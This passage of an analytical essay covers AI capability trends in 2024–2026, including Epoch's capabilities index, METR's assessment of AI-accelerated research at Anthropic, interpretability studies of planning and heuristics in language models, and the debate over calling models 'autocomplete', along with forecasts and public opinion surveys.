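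This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose every $a_j$ is 1, and model B scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. B's ability is then 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. If model C is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, its ability is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and 2 units above B's ability. C's expected score on the easy benchmark is therefore about 98%.

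Epoch stretches the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A point has no meaning beyond that.

An early Epoch analysis, with data to late 2025, found that the best score had grown by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. METR's time horizon also began growing 40% faster around October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three measures (the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. With data to September 2026, Epoch puts the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest.

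The acceleration itself is well supported. The link to reasoning models is weaker, for a few reasons:

- April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released the o1 preview. A fitted break can easily be off by some months, but a cause can't come after its effect.
- Heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, as Epoch points out. The timing can't tell them apart.
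- Every record-setting model after February 2025 counts as a reasoning model, so the comparison is partly between reasoning and non-reasoning models and partly between later and earlier ones.
- The best non-reasoning models were speeding up too. By Epoch's scores, they gained about 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then nearly 8 in the next eight months, up to GPT-4.5. With intervals of several points on each score, this is only suggestive.

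The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this sort of task, which would support the link between reinforcement learning and faster progress. But Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

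Given this evidence and the DeepSeek comparison, in which the base model stayed the same, the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it produced caused most of the acceleration in mathematics and code. Better data and ordinary post-training had probably started it slightly earlier.

### Do the gains from reinforcement learning run out?

Reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers had done so little of it. By one estimate that Epoch cites, they could increase it tenfold every four months. Starting from Epoch's ratio of 100 to 1, and holding pretraining fixed, the cost of continuing at that rate looks like this:

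| Month | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase barely raises the total budget, but the third multiplies it by more than five. Epoch therefore expected in September 2025 that the pace could not last much more than a year.

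Ord is more pessimistic about the cost. In OpenAI's charts for o1, raising the AIME score from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times the inference compute but 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. From these charts, he estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which used to be one GPT generation, would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Developers could afford the first such increase because they started from almost nothing, but they can't afford another. The estimate is limited because it relies on one early model's results on one contest. It also leaves out improvements that can get more from the same reinforcement learning compute.

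Progress on benchmarks did not begin to slow in 2026, as it should have if either argument fully described what happened next. The best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at about the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model in Epoch's data from the following two months beat Fable 5, but two months is too short to count as a slowdown. METR's horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in its November update.

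Developers may have kept up the pace by spending much more on reinforcement learning, or by returning to larger pretraining runs, as Epoch had predicted for GPT-6. AI models may also have begun to speed up the research. The pace alone therefore does not show that reinforcement learning is as cheap as it was.

### AI that helps to build AI

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, investigating how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

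The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The method fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the slope of the second by that of the first.

| Version of the estimate | Progress since October 2025, relative to before |
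|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range over other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

Including models that Anthropic has not released raises the estimate from about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

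Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to Fable 5, or 1.7 times as fast. Over the same months, the best score from any company kept rising at about 15 points a year. Anthropic was 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 and had taken the lead by June, so some of its acceleration may be catching up, which is usually easier than advancing the frontier. METR offers two other possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

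METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason, and it thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. But it compared Anthropic before and after a date with no control, so anything else that improved at the company during the year would look the same in the index. A proper control would be a second Anthropic that spent the same year building models without AI help. Other developers can't serve as controls because they use AI too.

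Readers also can't examine the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could accelerate other AI developers. METR could not describe its estimates of algorithmic progress or the details of possible bottlenecks. A review by an outside team with this much access is still far better evidence than a company's own statement. Brinsa (2026) gives an example in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

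Doubling overall progress would take a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, estimates how much larger. Growth in effective compute is the sum of growth in hardware and growth in the multipliers, on a logarithmic scale. If each used to contribute one unit a year, doubling the total from two to four with hardware unchanged requires three units from the multipliers, so researchers must find them three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

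$$\text{rate of discovery}\propto\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{experiment compute}}$$

and with the compute unchanged, effective labour has to rise by the square of three, or ninefold. Cotra's range is four to nine, and then about ten after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold uplift.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence that AI did. METR's own trial with programmers is a good reason to discount the staff's reports. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, instead started from the fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. This inference assumes the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues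 disagree with the conclusion. Writing code is also only one stage of the work, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of Claude's code has become the constraint.

Anthropic has tried to measure the help more directly with an index, included in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to no human involvement.

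By August, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the measured work and led 26% of it, but did none of it entirely by itself. The obvious weakness is that Claude did the rating. The index also measures how much of the work involves AI, not how much faster the work goes.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026, four months after the acceleration on Anthropic's index began, so AI-led research can't have started the acceleration. Either AI was already helping a good deal in a supporting role, or something else started it and AI took over later. METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 fits the second explanation better.

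## What critics, forecasters and the public believed, and how it compares

Much of the early argument over whether models were just autocomplete concerned what happens inside them, but nearly all the evidence was text they had written. Researchers have since examined networks' internal activity directly and changed it to see the effects. Their results rule out the simplest version of the autocomplete view, that a model contains only statistics about words. They also show models using rules of thumb where a person would use a general method.

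### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A player needs to know the current colour of the discs to work out which moves are legal, but the list of moves doesn't state it. The network, Othello-GPT, received each move as one of 60 tokens and learned to predict the next one in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

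The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They used probes to look for a board. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a fact from a network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. These probes classified each square as black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares when applied to the trained network, while the same kind of probe misclassified at least 25% on an untrained network.

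A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the board. They picked a square, decided what it should contain instead, and nudged the activations $x$ in whatever direction made the probe report the new board $B'$:

$$x'=x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far it is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the size of each nudge. If the network relies on this internal board, its predicted moves should now be legal on $B'$, even though the list of moves it received hasn't changed. The edit had this effect, reducing the average number of errors, measured against $B'$, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have appeared in the network's training data.

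Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations, had failed in this first study. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found the reason. Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. The simple probes work when the labels are changed to match. A failed probe may therefore only mean that researchers looked for the wrong thing.

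The network works out the board in a less impressive way, and seems to use a great many local rules, according to a 2024 follow-up, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. One rule is roughly "if someone plays A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves have passed, which helps because corners are rarely playable early on.

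I would not read too much into the word "heuristics" here, though.

A reader of the follow-up pointed out that even a textbook algorithm looks like many unrelated local checks when it runs in parallel. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it cannot replay up to 60 moves one after another, and a large set of local rules may be close to the best it can do.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

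Anthropic's researchers studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. They used a second network to break the model's activity into features, patterns that mostly respond to one concept each. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two lines. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the second line and choose a rhyme only at the last word.

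These features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and 70% of the lines ended with the injected word. One line about boxes of books became "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". In the carrot poem, the injection worked only at the line break.

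TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* contrasted the discovery that a model plans rhymes in advance with the view that models are just sophisticated autocomplete. The discovery is evidence against that view if "autocomplete" describes how models work internally, but not if it describes how they are trained. People who write couplets usually have a rhyme in mind, so looking ahead helps a model predict their next word. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

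Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using a much cheaper method. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference:

$$s=1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}}-\bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

Adding $s$ to the activations at a single token was enough to change the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With $s$ added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check that the whole second line led up to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the models fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance.

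Maar and colleagues call such planning universal, which seems too strong. In most of the models, the change worked only at the last word of the first line, which is the word the poem has to rhyme with. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also responded strongly at the line break, as Claude had. Making the network's representation of "wing" more like that of "night" should change the rhyme whether or not the model has picked one in advance. The effect on the words leading up to the rhyme is better evidence of planning.

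Two other studies support a narrower conclusion. In one of them, *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma 3 27B but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Those two models used the original rhyme word instead of the information at the line break.

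*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning, requiring that a model's internal representation of a future word also affect the words before it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, a model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Among the Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently. Smaller ones could often work out the answer to a sum but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, so the planned word was affecting the choice of article. In couplets, however, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

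Looking a word or two ahead therefore seems common among language models, and larger models do it better. The evidence that models choose a line's final word first and then build the whole line towards it comes from only a few models, all much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

### Rules of thumb in arithmetic and physics

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 plus 59 rather than recalling a memorised answer. One set of its features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it must end in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method children learn, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add.

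The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in unrelated text. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, it helped to predict the year of publication, which was 1959 plus the volume number. A table of memorised sums would not do that. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar middle position after examining several models. It found that they relied on many simple neurons, such as ones that respond when a number falls within a certain range, rather than on a robust algorithm or memorisation. This may be why GPT-4 could add in base 9 some of the time.

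*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the critics. Kepler could predict where planets would go, and Newton later explained why. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict them as well as Kepler could, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's laws should need only a few examples to do this. But the forces it predicted were inaccurate, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

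They ran a similar test with Othello by giving each board an arbitrary label and fine-tuning the networks on a few examples. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should give those games the same label. Instead, the networks tended to treat boards alike when they allowed the same next moves, even if the discs were different. This is compatible with the earlier Othello results, because a network can represent the board and use it to predict moves without using it to learn something new.

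Chomsky and colleagues argued in 2023 that prediction never amounts to explanation, and they were right about the orbit network. But that network was trained only on coordinates, while large language models are also trained on physics textbooks, so the experiment is weak evidence about what those models have learned about gravity. It is better evidence that accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee a good theory.

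### The argument over "autocomplete", 2024 to 2026

In summer 2024, before OpenAI released o1, Dean Ball argued in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* that training models with reinforcement learning was proving wrong the critics who called them "glorified autocomplete". Ball thought human preferences could not take models beyond human knowledge, and expected feedback from other AI models to replace them. He was right that something had to replace preferences, but the first big gains came from training on answers that a program could check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has also argued that "predicting the next word" no longer describes these systems because of reinforcement learning.

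Tyler Austin Harper took the opposite side in The Atlantic in June 2025. He wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and that they write by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". He is most convincing about feelings. A model that learned from text by people who have feelings would produce sympathetic sentences whether or not it felt anything, so those sentences are poor evidence that it does. But his description of guessing only covers how the text comes out. It doesn't establish that a model's inner workings lack understanding, or that models can never have it.

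Kelsey Piper replied in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). She typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a base model from 2019, and it continued the phrase with an invented story about a president who had resigned. She pointed out that modern assistants answer the question because of their post-training. The demonstration somewhat understates what base models can do, since GPT-2 was very weak and the much larger Llama base model named the right president before going off topic.

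Yue and colleagues found that base models could already solve many hard mathematics problems if they had enough attempts, so Piper goes too far when she attributes almost all of the models' intelligent behaviour to this later training. One of her readers argued the opposite, that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage and that fine-tuning only shifts the probabilities. The reader is right that the models still generate text one token at a time, and probably right that most of the knowledge comes from the base model. But reinforcement learning turns those probabilities into a policy for choosing tokens that earn reward, which makes "predictor" a misleading name.

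Piper's other argument is about limits. Claude installed GPT-2 on her laptop within five minutes when she asked. Meanwhile, it was modifying a video game for her, and when the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error, read it and fixed the fault. It is hard to see what limits "just autocomplete" would predict for such a system. Piper also says that for almost any computer task, the best way to predict what Claude will do is to imagine a very smart, motivated person. Epoch's tests suggest otherwise, since none of the six models it tested met the standard for employees on any task.

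In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argued that the goal that shaped a system doesn't describe the methods it ended up with. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing algebra isn't thinking about reproduction. According to a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain, like a language model, learns by predicting its next sensory input, yet nobody concludes that people only predict.

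In his example, a pure prediction task, Claude has to predict where a line of text will break. Anthropic found that the model tracks its position in the line as a point on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and rotates such curves to compare quantities. This is a calculation, very different from a list of which words follow which. The argument is a good answer to anyone who infers a model's inner workings from its training. But it can't show that a particular model has found a good method, and the orbit network hadn't found one.

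By 2026, some critics wanted to stop arguing about whether the systems worked. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) accepts that agents can write code and revise it until it runs. He still thinks "stochastic parrot" is the right description, and calls a group of agents a "stochastic flock". But he warns other critics against calling the technology useless, because systems that don't work "would pose no threat to labor". He objects instead that people produce software faster than anyone can review it, and that errors in a benefits system, for example, can accumulate unnoticed until someone wrongly loses a payment.

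This keeps the inner-workings reading and gives up most of the limits reading. The exception is Salvaggio's claim that invented facts are mathematically impossible to eliminate. Even if that is true of a model by itself, an agent can catch many of its own inventions by running its code or looking up a source. His point about accountability doesn't depend on how models work, and it is close to the footnote in the original parrots paper about who is accountable for the truth of the output.

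Two of the people who wrote that paper have continued to make their case. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. In Bender's view, programs that fold proteins, play chess and produce text are built for separate purposes, and giving them one label makes them look like a single thing that learns flexibly. This is a fair complaint about much of what companies sell as AI, but it fits language models less well, since the same model can now translate, write software, play unfamiliar games and help to prove theorems.

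In September 2026, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* that the summer's hacking incidents mainly revealed poor security, and that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked. In their view, talk of a "rogue model" makes a product sound powerful while shifting blame away from the company that built it. This last point is their strongest, and no benchmark result could refute it. The point about novelty had some merit at the time, because Claude's August result on the Riemann hypothesis relied heavily on published work, but it is much weaker after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

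Ted Chiang compared language models to a blurry copy of the web, but said he would drop the comparison if they wrote text good enough to train new models on. Models now write such text, and DeepSeek, for example, used some in training R1.

### Forecasts and outcomes

People who made numerical forecasts in 2022 mostly expected slower progress than occurred. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran that year, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025, which surprised even the experts, though one unlikely event doesn't prove that a forecaster was badly calibrated.

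Researchers changed their minds quickly after ChatGPT. In 2022, AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers who had published machine-learning papers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave an even chance by 2060. In autumn 2023 it asked 2,778 such researchers, and the date was 13 years earlier, 2047. Neither forecast can be checked yet, but a 13-year change between surveys about a year apart suggests that the exact date deserves little weight.

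Forecasts from inside the industry, by contrast, tended to be too optimistic. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". A colleague gave filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of what agents might do. A year later, Newport wrote in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that coding agents had become impressive but nothing comparable existed for other work. In one example, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu.

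Newport was right about 2025. He also concluded that nobody knew how to build such digital employees, and quoted Gary Marcus as saying that language models would never be able to deliver on the promises. That conclusion now looks weaker. Many programmers had begun to hand most of their coding to agents in the weeks before Newport wrote, and by late 2026 the best models scored 98% on routine tasks in web versions of office programs. Agents now have little trouble with drop-down menus, but they still struggle to do a whole job.

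*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, was unusual in giving benchmark scores with dates. It predicted that agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. Anthropic's best model was still at 80.9% that November and had passed 85% by May 2026, so the forecast was between five months and a year too early. That is a serious error in a scenario whose main events are only months apart, though a small one compared with giving a 2.3% chance to something that happened.

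On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a forecast, with a range, of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by year-end. She raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| January, 20th percentile | 15 hours |
| January, median | 24 hours |
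| January, 80th percentile | 40 hours |
| Revised guess, March | over 100 hours |

Within two months, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

The November measurement for GPT-6 Astra, about a work week, matches the 80th percentile of her January forecast. That forecast was too low, but not absurdly so, and no published measurement has confirmed the March one. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 80 hours by December. Horizon estimates are so uncertain that 80 hours is too close to 100 to conclude that she overcorrected.

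Cotra also doubted that the measure would keep its meaning for much longer. A bug that takes an hour to fix is hard to divide among several people, but teams routinely divide projects that last months. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make continued progress on a project of any size. She thought this probably would not fully work, because somebody has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

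### What the public thinks

The autocomplete view is popular online. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes a post with more than 70,000 likes saying that ChatGPT doesn't know things, "autocompletes sentences" and makes things up. The article calls this view a popular version of what critical academics have written and says it is especially common on the left.

Likes are a poor guide to what most people think. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked about 2,300 adults what happens when someone asks ChatGPT a question. The most common answer, from 45%, was that it looks up an exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 28% said it predicts the next words from patterns it has learned. People who call chatbots autocomplete are therefore better informed than most of the public, at least about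 how the text is produced. Someone who imagines a database has less reason to expect a chatbot to invent facts or solve a new problem.

One possible reason for the gap between public opinion and the measurements is that most people have not used the best models. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,123 American adults in early 2025, only 34% had ever used ChatGPT. Altman said in August 2025 that the share of free ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had just risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. So for most of the year after o1 came out, nearly all free users were judging AI by models that answered without reasoning at length. On the 2024 AIME problems, a model of that kind scored 9%, while a reasoning model scored 74%.

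This shows that people had different experiences with AI, but there is little evidence that those experiences explain their different opinions. Piper's impression is that programmers and economists are often amazed by AI while journalists and sociologists are scornful, and that the most important factor is whether someone's daily work gives them a reason to use it. This is plausible, especially because models improved fastest at work a program can check. But people's opinions could also affect their experiences, since those who think chatbots are useless are unlikely to pay for a better one.

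Experience with a strong model doesn't always persuade people, either. The reader who told Piper that everything is next-token prediction had used Claude to add a feature to a software project, spent a long time hunting for subtle bugs, and concluded that at best it had saved no time. Personal experience can also mislead people into overestimating AI. The developers in METR's first trial thought it had made them faster when it had slowed them down. A better test would give randomly chosen people access to a leading model for a few months and compare their opinions with those of people who kept using the free one.
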